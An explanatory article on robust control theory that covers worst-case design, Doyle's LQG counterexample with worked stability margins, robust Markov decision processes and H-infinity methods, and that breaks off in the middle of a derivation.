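# Worst-Case Analysis in Robust Control, and Why It Has Mostly Stayed with Linear Systems and Finite Decision Processes

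## The basic ideas of worst-case control

Robust control is the branch of control engineering in which engineers design a controller for a set of possible systems and disturbances, and judge it by its worst performance across that set. Ordinary design starts from a single mathematical model of a system, such as an aircraft, motor or chemical process. Every model is wrong to some degree, so the controller that performs best on the model may perform badly on the real system or fail outright.

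The field took shape in the late 1970s. For much of the previous two decades, engineers had worked on methods that computed the best controller for a given model without explicitly allowing for errors in it. In 1978 John Doyle published a two-state example in which such an optimal controller had almost no margin for error. Allen Tannenbaum in 1980 and George Zames in 1981 then treated uncertainty as a quantity, with some designs able to tolerate more of it than others. Robust versions of decision processes with finitely many states came later. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates active research on them to the mid-2000s. The two lines of work have mostly stayed within their original settings. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes H-infinity control, the best-known robust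 method, as worst-case design for linear systems, and the studies of robust decision processes that it reviews as work in finite settings.

### A car of uncertain mass

A car on cruise control is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, model one that must hold 20 metres per second. The car is the plant, meaning the system under control. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the plant will evolve, and the length of the list is the dimension. Here the list has one entry, the speed. The controller is the rule that turns the measured speed into a throttle setting. Since the throttle changes the speed and the measured speed in turn changes the throttle, the two form a loop, and engineers call this arrangement feedback. The plant obeys a force balance,

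$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = F - F_d,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed, $F$ the force from the engine, and $F_d$ the sum of the slope's pull, rolling friction and air drag. Drag grows with the square of the speed and comes to about 200 newtons at 20 metres per second in still air.

The designer faces two kinds of uncertainty. Hills and headwinds are disturbances, which act on the plant from outside and change during the trip. The mass is a source of model error, because the nominal car weighs 1,600 kilograms but the real one carries an unknown load. The uncertainty set contains every combination the designer wants to cover, such as any mass from 1,200 to 2,000 kilograms with any slope up to 4 degrees.

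The size of that set can determine whether the task is possible. According to Murray and Åström's figures, the engine delivers at most about 2,100 newtons at 20 metres per second in fourth gear. A 2,000-kilogram car needs about 1,760 newtons to hold that speed on a 4-degree slope and about 2,440 on a 6-degree slope. If the set includes 6-degree slopes, no controller can hold the speed in that gear.

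Murray and Åström's controller sets the throttle to 0.5 times the speed error plus 0.1 times the error accumulated so far. The accumulated part keeps changing until the error is gone, so the throttle settles at the right level for a heavy car or a steady hill, even though the car's mass is not an input to the controller. They simulate the same controller at 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 kilograms on a 4-degree slope. The problem also arises in practice. Nemeth (2015) designed an H-infinity cruise controller for a test vehicle, treated changes in mass and slope as disturbances, and simulated it on a stretch of highway between Mulhouse and Belfort.

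### The worst case and the average

The robust design problem has the form

$$\max_{K \in \mathcal{K}} \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; J(K,\delta).$$

Here $K$ is a controller from the permitted class $\mathcal{K}$, $\Delta$ is the uncertainty set, $\delta$ is one member of it, and $J$ measures performance. We can think of the inner minimum as the move of an imagined adversary who sees the controller and then picks the $\delta$ that makes it perform worst. The resulting maximum is the robust value, the best performance that any permitted controller can guarantee. The usual alternative puts a probability distribution $P$ on the uncertain quantities and maximises the average performance, $\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\,J(K,\delta)$.

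The two objectives can lead to quite different designs. Suppose the car has no feedback, and the designer must choose one fixed engine force for a flat road with a headwind between 0 and 10 metres per second. Drag depends on airspeed, so a fixed force holds the car at a fixed airspeed, and its ground speed is that airspeed minus the headwind. A force that gives an airspeed of 25 metres per second keeps the ground speed between 15 and 25, within 5 of the target of 20. Any other fixed force has a larger worst-case error. Now suppose there is no wind on nine days in ten and a headwind of 10 metres per second on the other. A force that gives an airspeed of 20 then has an average error of only 1, compared with 5 for the robust choice, but it leaves the car 10 metres per second too slow on the windy day.

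Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, defends the worst-case objective on practical grounds. It requires only the set of possible values, and a guarantee that a drone will not crash in gusts below 35 miles per hour may be easier to use than a detailed distribution of gusts. Tedrake also notes that the objective is pessimistic. The guaranteed performance can be far below what the system usually achieves, and a design that optimises the guarantee may be overly cautious.

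The designer must also decide when the adversary moves. A car's mass stays constant during a trip, while the wind changes from second to second. If the model lets the adversary reset the mass at every instant, the resulting guarantee still holds for the real car but is more pessimistic. Such a model is often easier to compute with.

### Linear systems, stability and gain

A system is linear if its responses add and scale: two disturbances together produce the sum of their separate effects, and a disturbance twice as large produces an effect twice as large. The car is not linear, because drag grows with the square of speed and the throttle cannot open past full. Close to a steady speed, though, a linear model is a good approximation. At 20 metres per second in fourth gear Murray and Åström obtain

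$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a\,x + b\,u, \qquad a \approx 0.0101,\quad b \approx 1.32,$$

with $x$ the deviation from the target speed and $u$ the deviation from the steady throttle setting. Both coefficients depend on the mass, since the same force accelerates a heavier car less.

Stability means that a deviation dies out once its cause has gone. Putting the controller's two terms into the linear model gives

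$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + (a + 0.5\,b)\,\frac{dx}{dt} + 0.1\,b\,x = 0,$$

the equation of a damped spring, and an equation of this form is stable exactly when both of its coefficients are positive. They are positive at every mass between 1,200 and 2,000 kilograms. Two lines of algebra have therefore dealt with infinitely many cars, which three simulations could not do.

Stability alone does not tell the designer how far a gust will push the car off its target speed. For that engineers use the gain. Let the energy of a signal be the integral of its square over time. The gain from a disturbance $w$ to an output $z$ is the smallest number $\gamma$ for which

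$$\int z(t)^2\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int w(t)^2\,dt$$

holds for every disturbance of finite energy, starting from rest. In a linear system the size of the disturbance drops out of the ratio, so one number covers gusts of all sizes. Take the disturbance on the linearised car to be the deceleration that wind or slope causes. Without a controller the gain to the speed error is $1/a$, about 99. With only the controller's proportional term, the one that multiplies the current error by 0.5, it is $1/(a + 0.5\,b)$, about 1.5. A steady push of 0.1 metres per second squared eventually costs the uncontrolled car about 10 metres per second and the controlled car 0.15.

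These figures hold only where the linear model is accurate. When Murray and Åström steepen the hill to 6 degrees, the throttle reaches its limit, and the accumulated error keeps growing with no further effect on the engine. The response no longer scales with the disturbance, and a gain computed from the linear model no longer guarantees a bound on it.

### Finite decision processes

Other plants are described by a finite list of conditions, such as a patient's possible states of health or the stock levels in a warehouse, rather than by speeds and angles. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has finitely many states, finitely many actions, a reward for each transition, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The controller of an MDP is usually called a policy. The process may run forever, so to keep the total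 reward finite, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1.

Grand-Clément gives an example with a start state, a good state and a bad state. The good state pays 1, the others pay nothing, and both the good and the bad state lead straight back to the start. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise, while action 2 swaps the two probabilities. To find the best policy, write $v(s)$ for the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from state $s$. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation

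$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \beta\,v(s')\bigr],$$

according to which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over where the action may lead, for the best available action. With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.9$ the best choice is action 1, and the values are 3.79 for the start, 4.41 for the good state and 3.41 for the bad one.

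The equation has exactly one solution, which we can find by starting from any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.9$ about 44 passes bring it below one per cent of its starting size.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes a robust MDP as a set of MDPs that differ in their transition probabilities, with a policy optimised for the worst member or, in some applications, the best. In the three-state example, if the designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the adversary picks 0.6, and the value guaranteed from the start falls from 3.79 to 2.84. In larger examples, much depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary may choose the transition probabilities separately at each state.

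### How many numbers a value function takes

The three values just computed form a value function, which gives the performance obtainable from each starting state. With this function, a controller can find the best action by looking only one step ahead. An MDP's value function is a list with one number per state. This is manageable for three states but impractical for a machine with ten components that can each be in ten conditions, since that machine has ten billion states.

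A continuous plant has infinitely many states, so its value function can't be listed state by state, and this approach depends on the function having a simple formula. It has one when the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic in state and control. Tedrake guesses that the value function is $x^{\mathsf T} S x$, where $S$ is a symmetric matrix, and algebra confirms the guess, even when an adversary picks the disturbance and is penalized quadratically for it. With $n$ state variables, specifying $S$ takes $n(n+1)/2$ numbers, which is one for the car and 78 for a drone with twelve state variables describing its position, orientation and velocities. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, call linear plants with quadratic cost "a rare exception" among problems with continuous states.

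When there is no formula for the solution, it is usually computed on a grid. With a hundred points per variable, the table has a hundred entries for the car and a trillion for a plant with six state variables. Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. Blondel and Tsitsiklis report a bound for discounted problems with smoothly varying data and no adversary. With $n$ state variables and $m$ controls, an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes work proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{2n+m}$. Halving the error multiplies the work by 8 for one state variable and one control, and by more than 16,000 for six and two. John Rust showed in 1997 that random sampling can get round this bound, but this helps only partly, because the smoothness constant in such estimates often grows exponentially with dimension too.

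Adding an adversary does not make the table any smaller. In a continuous game between controller and adversary, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, and a grid for it grows in the same way. Each of the following cases therefore raises much the same practical question of whether a manageable list of numbers can describe the robust value function, or a substitute that serves the same purpose.

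### Analysis, design and hard problems

In analysis, we test a given controller against the uncertainty set. In design, we search for a controller that passes. A design method can normally be used for analysis too, so analysis is generally easier. The stability check on the car was analysis, and similar checks can handle more complicated loops. Suppose a linear loop's equation has order $n$ and its coefficients depend on $m$ uncertain parameters only through sums and fixed multiples. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite a test that decides whether the loop is stable for all permitted values, in a number of steps proportional to $m^3n^2$. They listed the related design question, whether any permitted values make the loop stable, as open.

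If the coefficients contain products of two parameters, the analysis question becomes NP-hard. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows only as a power of the length of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check fast. Whether all those checkable problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Most specialists expect the answer to be no. But NP-hardness describes the worst instances, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis point out that people routinely solve NP-hard problems of practical size, exactly or approximately.

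Undecidability is a more serious obstacle, because no algorithm, however slow, can answer an undecidable problem correctly on every input. Even a simple nonlinearity can make a problem undecidable. One example is a system that multiplies its state by a fixed matrix at each step and then clips every entry to lie between 0 and 1, much as the car's throttle is limited to the range between closed and full. Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe a matrix with about a thousand rows for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting state, whether the state ever reaches zero. The question can still be decided for a car with one state variable, but the result rules out a general method for all systems of this type.

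When engineers cannot compute the worst case exactly, they settle for a bound, and it matters a great deal whether that bound is optimistic or safe. Trying out particular masses and winds gives an optimistic bound, since the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one found. A safe bound is at least as bad as the true worst case. Tedrake's example is a linear system under a bounded disturbance, where the engineer wants the set of all states the plant could reach. The exact set has flat faces, and its description grows at every step. To limit the computation, the engineer can replace the set at each step with a larger one that has a fixed number of faces. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the plant cannot reach any. If it does contain some, the engineer cannot tell whether the plant could reach them or whether they are there only because the set was enlarged.

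## An optimal two-state regulator with almost no safety margin

The two-state example that John Doyle published in 1978 has only one uncertain number, so we can work out its worst case exactly by hand. An error of about six per cent in that number makes the optimal loop unstable. Engineers had some reason to expect a larger margin, because a closely related design has generous safety margins.

### The regulator that measures everything

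That related design is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). It applies to a linear plant $dx/dt = Ax + Bu$ whose state variables the controller can all measure, and it minimises the cost

$$\int_0^\infty \bigl(x^{\mathsf T}Qx + R\,u^2\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $Q$ penalises deviations of the state and $R$ penalises control effort. The value function again has the form $x^{\mathsf T}Sx$, and $S$ solves the Riccati equation

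$$A^{\mathsf T}S + SA - SBR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}S + Q = 0.$$

The optimal control is $u = -R^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}Sx$. Doyle's example has

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad B=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad Q = q\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad R=1.$$

Left alone, this plant is unstable. Substitution confirms that $S = f\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$ with $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$, so the regulator is $u = -f\,(x_1+x_2)$.

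Suppose the actuator is stronger or weaker than the model assumes, and the plant receives $m\,u$ instead of $u$. The gain margin is the range of $m$ around 1 for which the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a sine wave's cycle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes US military specifications that required such margins in piloted aircraft to cover modelling errors, ageing parts and maintenance mistakes.

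An LQR with one input tolerates any increase in gain, a reduction to one half (6 decibels), and 60 degrees of phase shift. To see why, cut the loop at the plant's input and send in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The wave that comes back has a new size and phase, which we can write as a complex number $-g(j\omega)$. If $g(j\omega) = -1$, the returning wave exactly replaces the original and the oscillation sustains itself. Rudolf Kalman showed in 1964 that the Riccati equation forces $|1+g(j\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency. For Doyle's plant $g(s) = fs/(s-1)^2$, and a few lines of algebra give

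$$|1+g(j\omega)|^2 = 1 + \frac{q\,\omega^2}{(1+\omega^2)^2}.$$

So $g$ never enters the disc of radius 1 around $-1$. An actuator error $m$ brings the loop to the edge of instability only if $g = -1/m$ at some frequency, and that point lies inside the disc for every $m$ above one half. A pure phase shift can move $g$ to $-1$ only from a point on the unit circle, and the points on that circle outside the disc are at least 60 degrees from $-1$.

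We can also check the gain margin directly. With the actuator error included, the loop's characteristic equation is $s^2 + (mf-2)s + 1 = 0$, which is the damped-spring equation from the cruise-control example. The loop is stable exactly when $m > 2/f$. Since $f$ is always above 4, this lower limit on $m$ is always below one half. For $q=1$ it is 0.47.

The guarantee has conditions even when the controller can measure the whole state. With several inputs, the margins hold for simultaneous changes in all of them only if the matrix $R$ that weights the inputs is diagonal. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with a non-diagonal $R$ in which the gain margin can be arbitrarily small. Designers still rely on the result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), on a rolling oscillation of aircraft, uses it to guarantee the same input margins at every flight condition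 without checking each one separately.

### Estimating the state from a noisy sensor

Few plants have a sensor for every state variable. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore works from an estimate $\hat x$ that a Kalman filter supplies. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the plant itself, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference. If the disturbances and the sensor noise are Gaussian with known strengths, the designer can compute the best filter and the best regulator separately. Connecting the two gives the controller with the lowest average cost.

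In the mid-1970s engineers tried this method on realistic problems. In *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, Athans, Greene and colleagues designed a separate LQG controller for each of 16 flight conditions of a jet that NASA used to test digital flight control. The design rules excluded sensors for airspeed and altitude, so the flight computer inferred the flight condition from the filters' prediction errors and mixed the controllers' commands according to the resulting probabilities. The team warned that a controller designed for one flight condition could be unstable in another. The mixture performed well in their first simulations, but Safonov and Fan (1997) report in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* that a 1977 paper on the same aircraft reported disappointing results and conceded "certain theoretical weaknesses".

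The other study was classified and concerned the Trident submarine. Safonov and Fan recount that an LQG controller made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that in work on the submarine's automatic depth control, the loop became unstable when one of the two actuators saturated. A saturated actuator no longer responds to larger commands, so its effective gain falls towards zero, well below the one-half that even an LQR is guaranteed to tolerate. For plants that are stable without control, Lehtomaki and colleagues describe another way to compute the feedback so that the loop stays stable even if the gain drops to zero.

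Both studies led Michael Athans's group at MIT to work on robustness. In 1975 Athans's student P. K. Wong proved the LQR gain margins for several inputs changing at once, and Michael Safonov and Athans added the phase margin in 1976. Nobody had yet shown whether any such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter is in the loop.

### Doyle's calculation

Doyle keeps the plant above but lets the controller measure only $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. A random disturbance of intensity $\sigma$ pushes both state variables equally. The filtering problem then mirrors the control problem, and the best filter corrects both estimates by $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$ times the prediction error:

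$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = A\hat x + Bu + d\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix}(y-\hat x_1),\qquad u = -f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2).$$

If the plant receives $m\,u$ while the filter's model still assumes $u$, the two state variables and their two estimates have the characteristic polynomial

$$s^4 + (d+f-4)s^3 + (df-2d-2f+6)s^2 + \bigl[d+f-4+2(m-1)df\bigr]s + \bigl[1-(m-1)df\bigr].$$

The error $m-1$ appears only in the last two coefficients, with opposite signs. A stable loop needs both to be positive, which requires

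$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, so do $f$ and $d$, and both limits close in on 1.

Take $q=\sigma=1$. Then $f=d=2+\sqrt5\approx 4.236$ and $df\approx 17.94$, so the upper limit is $1+1/17.94\approx 1.056$ and the lower one comes out at 0.875. But for a polynomial of fourth order, positive coefficients are necessary for stability and not sufficient. Writing $a_i$ for the coefficient of $s^i$, the full test also requires $a_3a_2a_1 > a_1^2 + a_3^2a_0$. With $e=m-1$, this becomes approximately

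$$100 + 1161\,e - 1288\,e^2 > 0,$$

which fails once $e$ drops below $-0.079$. The true range is therefore 0.921 to 1.056. With both state variables measured, the same plant tolerated every $m$ above 0.47. The table gives the exact limits for other weights.

| $q=\sigma$ | $f=d$ | Lowest tolerated $m$ | Highest tolerated $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4.0 | 0.924 | 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.921 | 1.056 |
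| 100 | 12.2 | 0.938 | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

A large $q$ penalizes deviations heavily relative to control effort, and a large $\sigma$ means the filter is designed for strong disturbances. Doyle remarked that designers had often used these same adjustments, hoping to make a loop less sensitive.

The LQR margins disappear because the filter's model no longer matches the actuator when $m$ differs from 1. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that an LQG loop would keep the margins if the filter's model changed along with the plant, but a designer who does not know $m$ can't make that change. The LQG cost averages over random noise but holds $m$ at exactly 1, so it does not penalize a controller that a small change in $m$ would destabilize.

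### How much depends on the noise model

Sigurd Skogestad, a process-control researcher in Norway, later recomputed the example in a letter to Doyle. By then LQG had spread widely as part of model predictive control, which repeatedly re-solves an optimal control problem as the plant runs. Yet Skogestad heard little about fragile designs. Perhaps fragility rarely arises when engineers choose reasonable weights.

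No choice of weights helps in Doyle's example, because $f$ and $d$ are both above 4 and the upper limit on $m$ therefore never exceeds $1+1/16 = 1.0625$. Skogestad suspected that the noise model was the cause, since it has a single disturbance entering both state variables at once, and tried a disturbance that enters only where the control acts. At $q=\sigma=1$ this made little difference, and the loop tolerated $m$ from 0.91 to 1.08. At $\sigma=10^6$ the range widened to 0.52 to 6.05, with a phase margin of 51 degrees, and at $\sigma=10^{12}$ the loop had nearly the same margins as the LQR.

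Skogestad also tried a PID controller, which adds a term for the error's rate of change to the two terms of the cruise controller. He tuned it with a standard rule that treated the plant as a double integrator. The system stayed stable for any $m$ above one third and had a phase margin of 46 degrees. But the controller reacted so fast that a delay of 0.08 seconds would destabilise the system, compared with 0.13 seconds for Doyle's controller at $q=\sigma=1$.

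So the objection has some force, because the example needs its particular noise model to defeat every choice of weights. But the repair uses noise at least a million times stronger than in the original problem. At that level, $\sigma$ no longer describes a real disturbance and has become a tuning parameter that the designer adjusts until a separate check shows good margins. Doyle concluded that LQG solutions "provide no global system-independent guaranteed robustness properties", and that designers must test the margins of each design. One counterexample is enough to prove that no such guarantee exists, but it is not evidence that typical LQG controllers are fragile. Lehtomaki and colleagues call the example extreme and note that some LQG loops have better margins than the corresponding LQR loops. They also reproduce a published design that has a phase margin below 10 degrees, even though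 its time response appears reasonable.

Stable plants can have the same problem. Doyle wrote that stable examples are easy to construct but did not print one, and Skogestad asked for some in his letter. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) also states that margins can be poor for plants that are stable and minimum-phase (meaning that their inverses are stable too). But its own calculation uses a sampled version of Doyle's example, in which the gain can vary only between 0.9802 and 1.0007.

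### Recovering the margins

Doyle's note already suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned the idea into a procedure, now known as loop transfer recovery. The designer adds fictitious noise at the plant's input, and as its strength increases, the loop with the filter approaches the LQR loop. Skogestad's modified noise model does the same thing. According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, the method needs a minimum-phase plant, and it restores the margins at the plant's input or at its output but not necessarily at both. They also warn that even the LQR margins are inadequate if the feedback gains are so large that the loop acts at frequencies where the model's phase is completely uncertain.

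*An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) attributes a large body of 1980s research on restoring margins to the counterexample. Ursu and Toader (2026) argue that the flaw does not discredit LQG, because the fictitious noise gives designers enough freedom to correct it. That is a fair defence of LQG as a design tool, provided someone checks the resulting design.

The same sensitivity means that learning such a controller takes a lot of data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied a sampled variant of Doyle's plant whose unknown parameter is the input gain, the counterpart of $m$. They used one number, $r$, for both the control penalty and the variance of the sensor noise, and proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any stabilising linear controller that an algorithm learns from recorded data. The bound holds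 once there is enough data, and for small $r$ it scales as $r^{-3/2}$ divided by the number of recorded runs. If $r$ is a hundred times smaller, it therefore takes about a thousand times as many runs to keep the bound the same.

Thin margins also occur in controllers designed for working instruments. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, computed LQG controllers for a mirror-alignment loop at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. They wanted to reduce the noise that the existing hand-tuned controller feeds into the detector. Every LQG controller had a phase margin below 10 degrees. Engineers usually want at least 30, and LIGO's optics and mechanics drift during operation. They obtained usable margins by adding a bound on the loop's peak amplification to the LQG problem, a constraint taken from H-infinity control.

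## A linear system against the worst disturbance

LQG control minimises an average cost over noise of known strength, and in Doyle's example a small error in the actuator's gain was enough to make the loop unstable. H-infinity control instead minimises the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, which predates the method, the smaller this factor is, the larger the model error that the loop is guaranteed to tolerate.

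### Signals that shrink on each trip round the loop

We can split a feedback loop into two blocks that feed each other. One block, $M$, contains the model and the controller, and the other, $\Delta$, contains whatever the model gets wrong. Let the size of a signal be the square root of its energy, and let a block's gain be the most it can amplify that size. Suppose $M$ has a gain of at most 2 and $\Delta$ a gain of at most 0.4. A disturbance of size 1 then returns after one trip around the loop with size at most 0.8, after two trips with at most 0.64, and so on. The sizes of the disturbance and all its returns add up to at most $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, so the response stays bounded. The general result, called the small-gain theorem, is that the loop is stable if the gains of the two blocks multiply to less than 1.

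*On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (Zames, 1966) proved the theorem without assuming that either block is linear or constant in time. The proof uses only the sizes of signals, not their timing. A signal that returns out of step with the original may partly cancel it, so a loop can fail the test and still be stable.

For linear systems the test is exact, provided that $\Delta$ may be any stable linear system with gain below a given bound. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves this by constructing the harmful error. If $M$ amplifies a sine wave of some frequency by a factor of 1.25, $\Delta$ can shrink the wave by the same factor and delay it just enough to bring it back in step. The wave then returns unchanged and sustains itself. So a loop with a stable $M$ remains stable for every stable linear error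 of gain below $m$ exactly when the gain of $M$ is at most $1/m$. Engineers can also run the constructed error in a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what the failure would look like.

### The H-infinity norm

The gain of a stable linear system $G$ equals its H-infinity norm,

$$\|G\|_\infty = \max_{\omega}\;\bar\sigma\bigl(G(j\omega)\bigr),$$

where $G(j\omega)$ describes the response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. With one input and one output, $\bar\sigma$ is simply the amplification at that frequency, and the norm is the highest point of the curve. With several inputs, the amplification also depends on how the waves are distributed among them. The largest singular value, $\bar\sigma$, is the amplification for the worst distribution.

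The cruise controller shows why the maximum over frequency matters. With the proportional term alone, the linearised car amplifies slowly varying pushes most, by a factor of about 1.5. Adding the accumulated-error term removes the response to a steady push, but the norm stays at about 1.5 because the peak moves to 0.36 radians per second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second meets that frequency on hills about 350 metres apart.

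A frequency sweep can miss a narrow peak. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, use a test that cannot. For a stable system $dx/dt = Ax + Bw$ with output $z = Cx$, the norm is below $\gamma$ exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & \gamma^{-2}BB^{\mathsf T}\\ -C^{\mathsf T}C & -A^{\mathsf T}\end{bmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. For the car with its proportional term, $A = -0.67$ and $B = C = 1$, and the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{0.67^2 - 1/\gamma^2}$. They are real for $\gamma = 2$ and imaginary for $\gamma = 1$, and the change occurs at $1/0.67 \approx 1.5$. To find the norm of a larger system, the computer repeats the test with higher or lower values of $\gamma$ until it has the accuracy it needs.

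Applied to Doyle's LQG loop, the norm reproduces the fragility found earlier. Write the actuator error as $m = 1+\Delta$ and take $q=\sigma=1$. The rest of the loop, as seen from the error, has the frequency response

$$M(s) = \frac{17.94\,(1-2s)}{(s^2+\sqrt5\,s+1)^2},$$

which is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 17.94. The loop therefore tolerates every error smaller than $1/17.94 = 0.056$, and 1.056 was indeed the exact upper limit on $m$. On the other side the theorem guarantees stability only down to 0.944, while the true limit is 0.921. The difference arises because the theorem also covers errors that delay the signal, and a constant actuator gain cannot do that.

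### Weighting functions

Models are usually accurate for slow motions and poor for fast ones, so a single error size for all frequencies would be a crude description. Engineers use a weighting function $W$, a filter whose amplification at each frequency is the largest relative error they expect there. The true plant is then $G(1+W\Delta)$, with $\Delta$ any stable system of gain below 1. In this arrangement the error sees the response $-WT$, where

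$$T = \frac{GK}{1+GK},$$

and the loop is robustly stable exactly when $K$ stabilises the nominal plant and $\|WT\|_\infty \le 1$.

NASA's example has the plant $5/(s+2)$ and a weight that allows a model error of 10 per cent at low frequencies, 32 per cent at 6 radians per second and 150 per cent at 30. One controller has a bandwidth of 6 radians per second, so it responds effectively to changes up to about that speed. Its norm $\|WT\|_\infty$ is 0.3, so it would tolerate errors more than three times as large as the weight allows. A faster controller, with a bandwidth of 30, has a norm of 1.4 and fails. An error of 0.70 times the permitted size makes the loop oscillate at 199 radians per second. Yet its phase margin of 76 degrees would pass most conventional checks, because the phase margin measures only tolerance to lag and does not account for this model's poor accuracy at high frequencies.

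Weights can also specify how well the loop should perform. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the plant's output by $S = 1/(1+GK)$, so a designer who wants strong rejection of slow disturbances requires $\|W_pS\|_\infty < 1$, with a weight $W_p$ that is large at low frequencies. Since $S + T = 1$, $S$ and $T$ cannot both be small at the same frequency. The usual compromise is to make $S$ small where the model is accurate and $T$ small where it is not. According to the course notes *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, a loop with one input and one output meets the performance requirement for every permitted plant if $|W_pS| + |WT| < 1$ at all frequencies. This condition holds whenever the norm of the pair $(W_pS,\,WT)$ is below $1/\sqrt2$, so the designer can enforce the whole specification by bounding one norm.

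Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, proposed minimising such a norm. LQG and related methods assume that the disturbance has one known spectrum, but Zames pointed out that engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio equipment, for example, it may be a narrow band of sound anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. A worst-case norm covers the whole set. It also suits model errors, which Zames described as a ball of plants around the nominal one, because the norm of two systems in series is at most the product of their norms. The quadratic measure used in LQG has no comparable bound.

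Zames also found that the norm needs a weight to be useful for reducing sensitivity. No physical loop can react infinitely fast, so $S$ approaches 1 at high frequencies and its unweighted norm is at least 1, which is its value without feedback.

### A game on one state

To design a controller for the smallest norm, we can treat the disturbance as the move of an adversary. Take a plant with one state variable, $dx/dt = ax + u + w$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ the disturbance. The controller minimises and the adversary maximises

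$$\int_0^\infty \bigl(x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2\bigr)\,dt.$$

The adversary's score rises with larger deviations $x$ and larger control effort $u$, and falls by $\gamma^2$ for each unit of energy in the disturbance $w$. If the highest score it can reach from rest is zero, then the energy of $x$ and $u$ together is at most $\gamma^2$ times the energy of $w$ for every disturbance, which is what it means for the gain to be at most $\gamma$.

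Guess that the value function is $V = Px^2$. Along any path it changes at the rate $2Px(ax+u+w)$, and in optimal play the running cost and this change must cancel:

$$0 = \min_u \max_w \bigl[x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2w^2 + 2Px(ax+u+w)\bigr].$$

The terms with $w$ are $-\gamma^2w^2 + 2Pxw$, and their maximum is at $w = Px/\gamma^2$. The terms with $u$ are $u^2 + 2Pxu$, and their minimum is at $u = -Px$. Substituting both leaves a multiple of $x^2$, which is zero for all $x$ only if

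$$1 + 2aP - \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Bigr)P^2 = 0.$$

For $a = 1$, a plant that is unstable without control, and $\gamma = 2$, the positive solution is $P \approx 3.10$. Without an adversary, the last term is $P^2$ and the solution is $P \approx 2.41$, so the robust controller applies about 28 per cent more control at any given deviation. The worst disturbance is $w \approx 0.77x$, which always pushes the state away from the target and grows with the deviation. The state still decays at the rate 1.32 under this disturbance, compared with 2.10 under no disturbance.

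The same algebra yields the guarantee directly. For any $u$ and $w$,

$$x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2 + \frac{d}{dt}\bigl(Px^2\bigr) = (u+Px)^2 - \gamma^2\Bigl(w-\frac{Px}{\gamma^2}\Bigr)^2.$$

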